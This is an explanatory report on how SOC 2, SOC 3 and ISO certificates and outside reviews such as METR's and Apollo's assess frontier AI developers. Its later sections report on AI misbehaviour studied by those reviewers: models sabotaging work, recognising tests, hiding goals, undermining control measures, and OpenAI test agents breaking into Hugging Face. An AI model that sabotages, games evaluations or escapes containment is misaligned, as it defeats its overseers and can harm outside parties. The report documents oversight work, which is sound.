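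The developer can add a response, for example saying that it has now appointed a deputy approver. The auditor normally doesn't test this response, so the bank should not treat it as part of the opinion.

If there had been no block, or if both copies had gone to an engineer's laptop, the auditor would probably have qualified the opinion. Many real cases will be less clear than either of these. The judgement depends on how much weight the auditor gives to the second control, and auditors vary in how strict they are. *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* warns that firms which work quickly and keep clients satisfied win repeat business at the expense of rigour. (The AICPA has responded by making peer reviewers examine firms' SOC work.)

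### Controls that the auditor leaves to others

Many AI developers rent computers from a cloud provider, whose staff guard the building and maintain the machines. A developer can include the provider's controls in the examination, but the auditor then needs access to the provider. More often, the developer carves the provider out. The system description then explains what the provider does and which controls the developer expects it to have, but the auditor does not test those controls.

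If the developer in the example has carved out its cloud provider, its clean opinion depends on assumptions about the provider, such as that its guards keep strangers away from the machines that hold the weights. To check this, the bank would need the provider's own SOC 2 report, and it would have to compare the periods the two reports cover. If the developer's report runs to the end of December and the provider's ends in September, the bank has no audit evidence on the provider for the last three months. Suppliers often cover such a gap with a letter from their own management, which no auditor has tested.

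Customers are also responsible for some controls. *New whitepaper available*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, mentions a "shared responsibility model", under which the provider secures its cloud and the customer secures what it builds there. SOC 2 reports list what customers have to do, such as the bank canceling the access keys of employees who leave. If a former employee uses an old key to read the bank's prompts, the developer's controls may all have worked as the auditor said they did.

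Customers' duties matter less for protecting model weights, because customers normally can't access the weights. Suppliers carved out of the examination matter a lot, since anyone who controls the machines that store the weights may be able to copy them.

### What the public version leaves out

According to *A new frontier* in the Journal of Accountancy, SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports both concern the systems a company uses to process its users' data, but only SOC 3 reports are for general use. A SOC 3 report normally covers a period of time, as a Type 2 report does.

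| Item | SOC 2 Type 2 | SOC 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's opinion | Yes | Yes, in shorter form |
| Management's assertion | Yes | Yes |
| Systems covered | Detailed description | Summary of the boundaries |
| Promises to customers | Yes | The main ones |
| The company's controls | Listed one by one | No list |
| Tests and results | Yes, for each control | No |
| Exceptions | Every one the auditor found | Only those serious enough to change the opinion |
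| Carved-out suppliers | Their role and the controls expected of them | Usually a brief mention |
| Customers' duties | Full list | At most a brief mention |
| Permitted readers | Customers, partners and others who know the service | Anyone |

The core of the SOC 3 report for the developer in the example would be a sentence like this: "In our opinion, management's assertion that its controls were effective from January to June is fairly stated, in all material respects." Neither the two missing approvals nor the approval rule would appear in the report. A developer with twenty exceptions could publish the same sentence as one with none, provided its auditor judged none of the twenty serious enough to affect the opinion.

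A SOC 3 report can still show what the audit covered. AWS has long published SOC 3 reports that list the cloud services and data-centre regions covered. A customer can check whether the auditor examined a particular service, but not how the controls over it performed in testing.

Most of what SOC 3 omits, such as the software behind each control, would be useful to a thief. But the developer could safely say that 2 of 40 approvals were missing and that it has since fixed the cause. The SOC 3 format includes neither results like this nor the number of controls the auditor tested. A public letter on model weights could include both without adding much risk.

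SOC 3 is a likely template for public letters about AI. Danielle Supkis Cheek, an executive at the accounting software company Caseware, told the Journal of Accountancy that most people who present the results of an AI evaluation to customers "take a page out of the SOC playbook" and write something like a summary SOC 3.

### A report on the whole company

In 2017 the AICPA introduced a different public report, SOC for Cybersecurity. AICPA's *SOC for Cybersecurity* describes it as an accountant's report on an organisation's "enterprise-wide cybersecurity risk management program". The company describes its programme, management asserts that the controls were effective, and the auditor gives an opinion. Anyone can read the report, including investors and directors, and like a SOC 3 report it doesn't list the tests.

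An examination of a company's whole security programme would be a better starting point for model weights than SOC 2, because it should include the developer's research computers whether or not any customer uses them. But management sets the security objectives against which the auditor judges the programme, and a company can also commission an examination of only part of its business. A developer whose stated objective was to protect customer data could get a clean opinion from which readers would learn little about the security of its weights.

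There is little evidence of how often companies use SOC for Cybersecurity, but buyers do not routinely request it as they do SOC 2. There are some plausible reasons. Customers mostly care about the service they are buying, which SOC 2 covers in more detail. Examining a whole company also costs more than examining one product. Listed companies might have bought the report to support their statements to investors, but the SEC's 2023 rules require no independent check of those statements. Perhaps most importantly, a company that publishes an opinion on its whole security programme risks some embarrassment and gains few sales. These reasons would apply to AI developers too, unless a law or a large customer changed the incentives.

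The whole-company report's standing could weaken further. The AICPA's 2016 draft of today's criteria applied to both SOC 2 and examinations of a company's cyber risk programme, according to IAS Plus' *AICPA Proposed Revision of Trust Services Criteria* (2017). In *The future of SOC reporting*, the accounting firm KPMG says it expects the next version to be designed specifically for SOC 2 and SOC 3. Auditors could still use another standard for the whole-company report, such as the US government's cybersecurity framework.

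### Which systems do AI developers' reports cover?

OpenAI and Anthropic offer SOC 2 reports to business customers, and Google publishes SOC 3 reports on its cloud services, through which it sells access to its Gemini models. An anonymous wiki, also called State of AI, lists one OpenAI Type 2 report as covering 1 January to 30 June 2025 and cites OpenAI's trust portal. The entry doesn't name the auditor or the systems covered, and the wiki is weak evidence even for the dates.

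Developers that sell to businesses have the strongest reason to buy these reports. On the law firm Jackson Lewis' *We Get Privacy* podcast, Eric Ratcliffe of the audit firm 360 Advanced said that a SOC report is for "any vendor handling customer data", typically when one business sells to another. His firm hires a competitor to examine it every year for this reason. Meta's AI reaches people largely through consumer apps, so Meta has less commercial reason to get a report on it.

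A SOC 2 report on a developer's customer products probably covers some model weights but misses the most valuable ones. To answer the bank's questions, the developer has to keep a copy of the model on servers that also process the bank's prompts. Those servers are part of the service, so the auditor should examine who can log in to them. An unreleased model, however, may spend months on a research cluster, a large group of computers for training and experiments that never receives customer data. The developer can leave that cluster out of its system description without breaking any rule, because the description covers a service to customers.

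The auditor's tests of product security are also evidence about research security where the two share controls, such as a login system, staff background checks or laptop security. But the research cluster might have looser rules than the product servers, because researchers need to copy and change models all day, and an auditor who never examined the cluster would not know this.

The developer's promises to customers limit the examination in a similar way. If a thief steals the weights of the model that the bank uses but doesn't touch the bank's data, the developer may still have kept every promise in its system description. The auditor would treat the break-in as evidence about the login controls, but the opinion concerns the developer's commitments to customers, and few customers would think to ask for a commitment about the developer's own property.

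A developer could go further by putting the research cluster inside the boundary and promising customers that it will protect its weights. It could also add the confidentiality category, which can cover a company's own trade secrets as well as its customers' information. Someone with the full SOC 2 report could check for all of this by looking for the cluster in the system description and for weights among the commitments. Someone with only the SOC 3 report would have to rely on its summary of the boundaries, where a phrase like "the systems supporting our business products" probably means that the cluster was left out.

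### The criteria in 2026

SOC 2 auditors still use criteria from 2017, none of which are specific to AI. The AICPA's 2022 update changed only the points of focus and guidance (EY, 2022). Baker Tilly therefore advises fitting AI risks into the existing criteria. This can work for model weights, because they are valuable files and the general rules on access, monitoring and change apply to them. But an auditor may not recognise what is unusual about them. For example, a service that answers customers' questions has to keep the weights loaded in memory on many machines at once, which makes them harder to secure than a typical trade secret.

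In October 2026 the AICPA published a draft revision of the SOC 2 criteria. According to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026), the draft would merge overlapping criteria and add points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation (tricking a model through its input), data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), training data management, disclosure of AI-generated output and automated decisions. Most of these concern how a model behaves or what goes into it. Umesh's list does not include model theft, though the general criteria on access would still apply. If the new points of focus work like the current ones, companies would not have to address every one.

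The AICPA is taking comments on its draft criteria until 15 January 2027. If it approves them, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although companies may adopt them earlier. A twelve-month examination beginning on that date would end in late December 2028. Some customers would therefore not see a report under the new criteria until 2029, by which time frontier developers will probably have replaced their models several times.

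### Pairing SOC 2 with a test of AI agents

The AICPA is also trying a quicker kind of review. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported in October that the AICPA had partnered with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The partners describe their offering as the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, the start-up's own standard, and includes quarterly retesting, according to *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an article by the head of the audit firm Schellman. The Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, reports that the offering is being piloted and should fully launch in early 2027.

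AIUC-1 dates from 2025 and has more than 50 controls, covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. An accounting firm reviews the evidence, while AIUC tests the agent with thousands of hostile prompts and decides whether to issue a certificate. Schellman (2026) was the first firm authorised to do these reviews. Sensiba (2026), another accounting firm, says its staff examine the agent's production code, configuration and logs. AIUC observed Sensiba's first audit, of the customer-service platform Cresta, before fully accrediting the firm.

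Unlike SOC 2, this has someone attack the product and repeat the test every three months. A SOC 2 auditor mainly reviews how controls worked in the past. The retests are a clear improvement for AI systems that change every few weeks.

Most of the weaknesses come from AIUC's many roles. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. The critic Zack Korman sees a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC's founders reply that careless certificates would cost them money, because they would have to pay for losses from the agents they insure. This is a fair point about insured losses, but it doesn't address harm to people who hold no policy. The company seeking the certificate also chooses its auditor and which agent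 to submit, and AIUC-1 does not define "agent".

Combining AIUC's testing with a SOC 2 examination adds little assurance about the security of model weights. AIUC tests whether someone can trick a particular agent into misbehaving, and the SOC 2 auditor examines the service around that agent. A developer could pass both while its next model is stored on a research cluster that neither has examined.

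## What does an ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 certificate show about an AI developer?

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers a company's information security management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, reviews and records the company uses to find and deal with security risks. The auditor judges the company's controls, as a SOC 2 auditor does, but also examines how the company decides which controls it needs and whether it maintains them. Two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, publish the standard jointly, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all obtained certificates. The certificate doesn't grade how well a company would resist an attack, so a reader can't convert it into one of RAND's five levels.

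### How a company earns the certificate

The process starts with a risk assessment. Staff list what could go wrong with the company's information, estimate how likely and how damaging each event would be, and compare each risk with the level management is willing to accept. If a risk is above that level, the company can add controls, give up the risky activity, share the risk with an insurer, or knowingly accept it. The manager responsible for each risk has to approve the plan and any remaining risk.

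Suppose the developer in the earlier example rates likelihood and damage from 1 to 5, multiplies them, and acts on any score above 10. It rates theft of the weights by a dishonest engineer 3 for likelihood and 5 for damage. The score is 15, so it introduces its approval rule, which lowers the likelihood to 1 and the score to 5. It rates theft by a foreign intelligence service 2 for likelihood and 5 for damage. The score is 10, so it does nothing more about that risk. A more worried developer would have rated the likelihood 4, giving a score of 20, and had to act.

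Both could get the certificate. The standard requires a consistent method, and an auditor can object if the company ignored obvious evidence such as a recent break-in, but the company chooses the scale and the cut-off. It also judges damage partly by its own interests. *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*, by Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, quotes ISO's definition of an information security management system, which ends "to achieve business objectives". Judging damage this way, like the SEC's materiality test, may give little weight to quiet theft by a foreign state.

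The developer then compares its chosen controls with the 93 in Annex A of the standard to check that it hasn't missed any it needs. It records the result in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it needs, why it needs them and whether they are in place, and explains why it left out any Annex A control. The entries in Annex A are short and general. For example, one that matters for weights calls for measures against data leakage on systems that handle sensitive information. The developer could meet it with either the 10-gigabyte alarm or the one-gigabyte network limit from the earlier example, though the limit gives much stronger protection.

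The external audit has two stages, as Özmen and colleagues describe. In stage 1 the auditor reads the documentation, and in stage 2 checks whether the company's practice matches it. The whole process, including the company's preparation, typically takes 6 to 18 months and can cost more than €50,000. Auditors call a failure to meet the standard a non-conformity. The company must correct a major non-conformity before it gets the certificate, but for a minor one it usually needs only an acceptable plan to fix it. The two missing approvals in the example would probably be minor.

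The certificate normally lasts three years. The auditor returns every year for a surveillance audit, which need not cover the whole system, and does a fuller recertification audit at the end. Between audits, the company must reassess its risks after significant changes, such as moving its model weights to a new cluster, but outsiders cannot see whether it did.

### Reading the scope lines

The public sees the certificate, which lists the company, the standard and the dates and describes the scope in a sentence or two, sometimes with a long annex of services and addresses. The risk assessment, the auditor's findings and usually the Statement of Applicability stay private.

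OpenAI's certificate covers the management system for its "API, ChatGPT Enterprise, and ChatGPT Edu services", according to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*. (Other companies' software uses the models through the API.) OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, adds several business products to the ISO 27001 list, including its coding assistant Codex and a version of ChatGPT for healthcare. It does not list consumer ChatGPT or the systems on which OpenAI trains and tests models before release. The consumer and business versions may well share servers, and some of the same protection would then apply to both, but the certificate's stated scope doesn't show whether they do.

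The Google certificate that EY CertifyPoint (2024) reissued in January 2024 is limited to "Enterprise Customers" and to "selected production infrastructure" at the sites it lists. Most of its six pages list data centres and offices around the world, and all 93 controls in Annex A were in scope. The offices include London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, but a listing means only that some of what happens at that address is in scope, so a reader can't infer that the auditor looked at DeepMind's research systems. That certificate expired in May 2024, but EY CertifyPoint (2025) kept the limit to enterprise customers in a Google certificate that runs to May 2027.

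Google Cloud (2026) also lists the services its certificates and reports cover. The list marks Generative AI on Vertex AI, through which Google sells access to its models, as covered by the ISO 27001 certificate and the SOC reports. Going by the column headings in the May version, the same row is blank under penetration testing. This means the penetration testing report Google offers customers doesn't cover the service, though someone may still have tested it.

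Microsoft's certificate has the widest of these scopes. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2024), which expired in June 2026, covers Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and related online services "including their development, operations, and infrastructure". Its hundreds of entries include the Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models, and Azure Singularity, a Microsoft system for scheduling AI training and other large computing jobs. Part of the training infrastructure may therefore have been in scope, which is more than a reader can conclude from OpenAI's or Google's wording. A model trained or stored elsewhere in Microsoft would still be outside the scope. The certificate also applies only to the copies of OpenAI's weights on Microsoft's service, so whether the copies OpenAI keeps are covered depends on the scope of OpenAI's own certificate.

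Anthropic lists an ISO 27001 certificate in a help article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, and sends readers to its trust portal to request copies.

Certification bodies acknowledge the limits of their own work. Schellman warns that its audits are "not designed to detect or prevent criminal activity" that might lead to a breach. EY CertifyPoint cites the limits of checking samples and states that the certificate gives no form of assurance about the certified organisation's performance. A SOC 2 auditor does give assurance, within the scope the company has set.

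| | ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | SOC 2 Type 2 opinion |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor judges | Whether the company's system for managing security risks meets the standard | Whether the controls worked well enough to keep the company's promises to customers |
| Period | Usually the next three years, with yearly checks | A past period, often six or twelve months |
| What the public can read | The certificate, with scope and dates | Nothing, unless the company also publishes a SOC 3 report with the short opinion |
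| After a failure | The company corrects it, or the certification body suspends or withdraws the certificate | The auditor lists an exception in the full report and, if it is serious, qualifies the opinion |

The difference in period matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose a thief copies the developer's weights in May. A SOC 2 report on the previous year remains true, because it covers only that year. The ISO certificate still has two years left, so the certification body has to decide whether the company's system is sound enough for it to keep the certificate. The certification body must tell anyone who asks whether the certificate is still valid. But if the company fixes the fault and keeps its certificate, the public may never hear that the certificate was in question.

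### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 for companies that develop or use AI. It sets out how to manage the risks of AI and has the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001, so a company can run the two management systems together. The company assesses those risks and the impact of its AI systems on individuals, groups and society. For instance, a developer might record that its chatbot could mislead someone about a medicine, then decide how to test for this and what to tell users.

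The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 could correct one weakness of ISO/IEC 27001, because it covers more than the developer's own losses. The developer could count theft of the weights among the possible impacts and protect them accordingly, but ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require this. Its 38 suggested controls mostly concern areas such as data quality, documentation, testing, suppliers and information for users, and none sets a level of protection for weights. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

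Most of the large developers now claim to meet it:

- AWS announced its certificate in November 2024. It covers four services, including Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers. A surveillance audit a year later produced no findings.
- Google (2024) announced one for the Gemini app on 6 December, and Google Cloud followed on 18 December. Manfra (2024), in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, does not name the certification body, but Google Cloud points readers to IAF CertSearch, a public database of certificates.
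- Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025. Schellman issued it, with accreditation from ANAB, an American body that checks certifiers.
- Microsoft has one for Azure AI Foundry Models, its catalogue of models for customers, and for its Security Copilot. The certification body was Mastermind.
- OpenAI claims the widest coverage, with a management system for its "consumer and business AI products and models". On OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page there is a badge reading "ISO 42001 Certified", but no date and no certification body.

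OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers its models, but it concerns responsible AI management in general. Its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which deals with security, is for business products. A reader who saw both badges might assume that an auditor had examined the security of the models, which neither certificate shows.

Some companies encourage readers to infer too much from a certificate. Google told customers that the standard certifies that Gemini "has been developed, deployed, and maintained responsibly". A certification body would have to judge the product itself to support that claim, but it examines how a company manages AI risk. Anthropic more carefully describes its certification as independent validation that it has a framework for finding and reducing risks.

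A certificate doesn't show how hard the standard is to meet. IBM, which makes the Granite models, got its certificate from Schellman in under three months with no non-conformities, and attributed this to its mature governance. That may be right, since a large company with other ISO systems has already done much of the work. But IBM's result would also be expected if the standard required little beyond what such companies already do.

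### Do certified companies have fewer breaches?

BSI, which sells certificates, reports in *How an information security management system can help your business* that security incidents fell at 51.6% of certified organisations. The figure comes from a 2013 survey in which more than half the respondents had 250 employees or fewer (BSI, 2013). The organisations appear to have reported their own incidents, and they have some reason to think well of a process they paid for. The figure also lacks a comparison with uncertified companies, so it can't show whether certification reduced incidents.

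Researchers have studied certification's financial effects more often than its effect on breaches, because share prices are public and breaches often are not. Özmen and colleagues review this work and call the findings mixed. Two studies, of 32 American companies and of 25 European and American ones, found no gain in share price. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* found a positive and statistically significant market reaction to 111 announcements. Podrecca and colleagues studied 143 companies listed in the US and found better profitability and labour productivity after certification. The two studies that found no gain had the smallest samples and could easily have missed a modest effect.

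Even a solid rise in share price would be poor evidence of security, because investors see the same certificate as everyone else. Buying shares shows that they believe it or expect customers to.

Studies that sample only breached organisations cannot show whether certification makes a breach less likely, because they don't count the certified organisations that had none. Pandey's thesis, for example, compared certified and uncertified organisations among 40 major breaches from 2014–2015 and 2019–2024, and identified access control, operations security and supplier relations as the areas most relevant to prevention.

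PECB's *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches* draws a stronger conclusion from weaker evidence. PECB, which sells ISO training and certificates, recommends certification because no certified company was among the largest breaches of 2014–2015. But certificates were rare. If 2% of comparable companies held one and certification had no effect, a list of 40 breached companies would still have about a 45% chance of including no certified company (0.98^40 ≈ 0.45).

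South Korea has seen the opposite pattern. Its national certificate, ISMS-P, is modelled on ISO/IEC 27001 and its companion standard 27002. The telecoms companies SK Telecom and KT, the card issuer Lotte Card and the online retailer Coupang all had Korean certificates and suffered breaches, according to two reports in Asia Business Daily. One of them, *ISMS Reduced to "Formal Certification"... Hacking Surges After Yoon Administration's Simplification Policy*, also cites critics who complain that nobody re-examines a company's security after a breach to find out what the auditors missed.

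The South Korean government responded in December 2025 with tougher rules for cancelling certificates, and in April 2026 it announced an overhaul of its certification framework. Shin & Kim's *South Korea to Overhaul ISMS/ISMS-P Certification Framework* (2026) describes the target as "the gap between paper compliance and actual security". According to Yulchon's *ISMS/ISMS-P Reform in Korea* (2026), the overhaul is meant to replace one-off inspections of documents with continuous monitoring of how companies operate.

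These breaches show that certified companies can fail badly. They don't show that certificates are useless, for the same reason that PECB's list doesn't show that they work. Korea requires many large telecoms and internet companies to hold a certificate, so a large Korean company that suffers a breach is likely to have one whether or not certification improves security.

Comparing the breach rates of certified and uncertified companies would be an improvement, but the result would be hard to interpret because companies choose whether to get certified. Careful companies may find certification easy and get it early, which would make the certificate look more protective than it is. Other companies seek one after a breach, or because they hold data that thieves want and customers worry about, which would make it look less protective. Certified companies may also detect and report more of their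 breaches, which would have the same effect.

A legal requirement removes much of that choice. Asia Business Daily reports that Korea plans to make ISMS-P certification mandatory for some companies from 2027. If the government sets a size threshold, researchers could compare companies just above it with companies just below it, which should otherwise be similar. But they would learn mostly about thefts of customer data. There are too few frontier developers for such a comparison, and several already hold the certificate.

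## What have outside reviewers of frontier developers seen, and what have they published?

SOC 2 auditors and ISO certifiers mostly look at the systems behind a developer's commercial products. Since 2025 a few research groups have seen far more, including unreleased models, training records and unpublished risk assessments. But developers mostly invited these groups to judge how dangerous the models are, not how easily someone could steal them.

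### What the safety frameworks promise

Developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they will handle severe risks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. Every company except South Korea's Naver promises to protect its model weights. All twelve frameworks cover accountability, which METR describes as intentions to set up internal and external oversight.

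Intentions of this kind are vague enough that a company could let outsiders repeat its tests of a model's hacking skills and call this external oversight, without ever giving them access to the servers that hold the weights. Google DeepMind and Meta promise stronger measures once a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities, but they mainly judge for themselves whether it has. xAI's framework is even vaguer, outlining procedures that the company "may utilize".

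Two of the frameworks dealt more directly with outside security checks. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic expected independent specialists to test its defences, with the findings going to management. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, listed regular validation by outside auditors and a public summary of their findings among its security controls. OpenAI may be using its SOC and ISO documents to meet this part of the framework.

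In February 2026 Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3, which relies heavily on Risk Reports. The company uses these reports to explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. Outside reviewers have examined parts of them in confidence and published their conclusions, so the reports are the best available test of how this arrangement works at an AI company.

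### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic tried the arrangement in 2025. It argued in a report that its models posed no significant risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR (2025) received the unredacted report, a draft of a critical review by one of Anthropic's own teams, and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. METR explained that both Anthropic's report and the outside review went through several revisions as a result.

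Revisions are useful, but if a company fixes every weak argument before publication, readers may never learn what the reviewer first found. METR handled this well in its next review, of the sabotage report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. It published separate reviews of the version dated 11 February 2026 and the revision dated 3 March. METR (2026) advised readers to use the review of the February version, because it covers the report as METR first received it.

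The public version of the Opus 4.6 report had five redacted passages. METR read all five and assessed how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were right, whether it had reasonably balanced its interests against the public's, and whether any of the missing text bore on METR's disagreements. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic labelled four passages as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR corrected two of the labels. One of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and METR would have described the fifth as a matter of "public safety and operational security".

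METR concluded that publishing the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although part of one could have been published with little downside. It added that the redacted text had little influence on its conclusions, so a reader who trusts METR can treat the public report as nearly complete. Readers of an ordinary SOC 3 report lack this assurance because the auditor doesn't comment on what the company left out.

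METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, that the risk of a catastrophe due largely to the model's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It disagreed with much of the argument for it:

- Anthropic had tested the model in invented situations where it might misbehave. METR suspected that the model could tell it was in a test, which would make good behaviour there less reassuring.
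- Anthropic claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals during testing. METR marked itself "uncertain" about this claim.
- To show that the model could not do much on its own, Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its employees. METR doubted that this would catch worrying new abilities.

METR also admitted that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Its confidence therefore rested partly on public evidence.

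METR downgraded or dropped some of its other objections after private exchanges with Anthropic. It had criticised Anthropic's check on whether training rewarded the model for seeking power, and downgraded the problem from significant to minor after Anthropic sent more results. METR published one detail from that exchange, that the check had failed to run on 4% of the training environments. Anthropic also told METR that one of Anthropic's own experiments on covert sabotage had flaws and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more inclined to expect mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. METR dropped another objection because Anthropic had explained what caused a change in the model's behaviour, but it didn't publish the explanation.

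The public can follow only part of this reasoning, but it learns which objections METR dropped after private correspondence. That is much more than it would learn from an opinion alone.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the danger that automated research might speed up AI development beyond what people can manage. It again published an original and an updated review.

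### The November assessment and its redactions

From 12 August to 29 October that year, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, computing power used in training, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

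METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also had a private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report and used what it had seen to check the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but called it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

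Under the publication terms, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended much on the redacted material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative but left METR free to share its broadest conclusions about risk. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

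Within the same year, METR had one case at the same company where the redactions hardly mattered and another where they covered most of the best evidence. Outsiders could not have told these cases apart if METR had lacked the right to comment on redactions. Granting that right creates almost no security risk for a developer, and it's hard to see a good reason for an auditor of model weights to sign an agreement without it.

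METR warned that much of the unpublished evidence was open to several interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. METR saw no major bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration in the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment for this conclusion, though METR itself was not confident about it.

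Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that an explanation of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" to go faster. Companies that opposed the SEC's disclosure rules similarly said disclosure would give attackers a roadmap. The argument is stronger in Anthropic's case because a rival could copy a research method directly, but outsiders again cannot tell the commercial motive from the safety one.

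Bad findings clearly did appear in one sense, because METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic had missed its own warning sign. In a personal comment quoted by Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and read the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" as already crossed. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and may not have minded investors hearing that its research had doubled in speed. A finding that its weights were easy to steal would be a harder test of whether it allows bad news to be published. It is also unclear who paid for METR's time on these reviews.

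According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one of Anthropic's risk reports includes a review by the company's own model, Mythos 5, which had access to internal Slack channels, internal documents and the code base. The model could presumably read far more than METR's small team could, but Anthropic trained it, so its review should not count as an outside opinion.

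### Reviews of other developers

In early 2026 METR also ran a pilot with several developers. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw "chain of thought" (the text it produces while working through a problem), and to non-public information on how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each participant and then a public one on all of them. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participants approved which non-public information METR could disclose. A developer could also withdraw without public notice. This probably made it easier to recruit companies, but readers cannot rule out that a company with worse results dropped out.

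The next review began after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, in July 2026. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. They had two days on site at first and six in total after OpenAI invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) There was so much material that the researchers had AI agents do a lot of the analysis, though they described the agents as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

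The researchers published their findings and acknowledged these limits. They studied what the agents did and why. The incident was also a containment failure, which is more relevant to whether weights could leave a company, but six days would not be enough to judge a developer's security as a whole. An auditor of the weights would also have a large volume of records to review, since a log of everyone who opened a file can run to millions of lines.

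### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, after the details of the Hugging Face attack came out, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", matching a pledge by Anthropic. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. "Embedded" assessors work inside the company for a time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord.

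The four reviewers are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, set out its plan in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire builds tools for looking inside models.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Planned publication |
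|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the measures that control them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, with selected released and unreleased models, training data and records of flagged behaviour | Two reports, one on training and one on tests, internal use and detection |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and probably a further test of its monitoring | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Reports to follow |
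| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, their chains of thought, selected tests and safety documents | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its own researchers and software, working on OpenAI's models | Lessons as the work goes on, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

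None of the four is about protecting model weights. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend, and on safeguards for models during training and internal use.

Transluce has disclosed the most about its financial terms. It is taking no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing power, equipment and desks. The terms for the other three are less clear. Goodfire looks the least independent, since its main audience is OpenAI's own staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares its role to contract work, but also cites a press report that Goodfire turned down a possible OpenAI takeover worth more than $5 billion.

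Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask for confidential information in the reports to be redacted, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo has the right to explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

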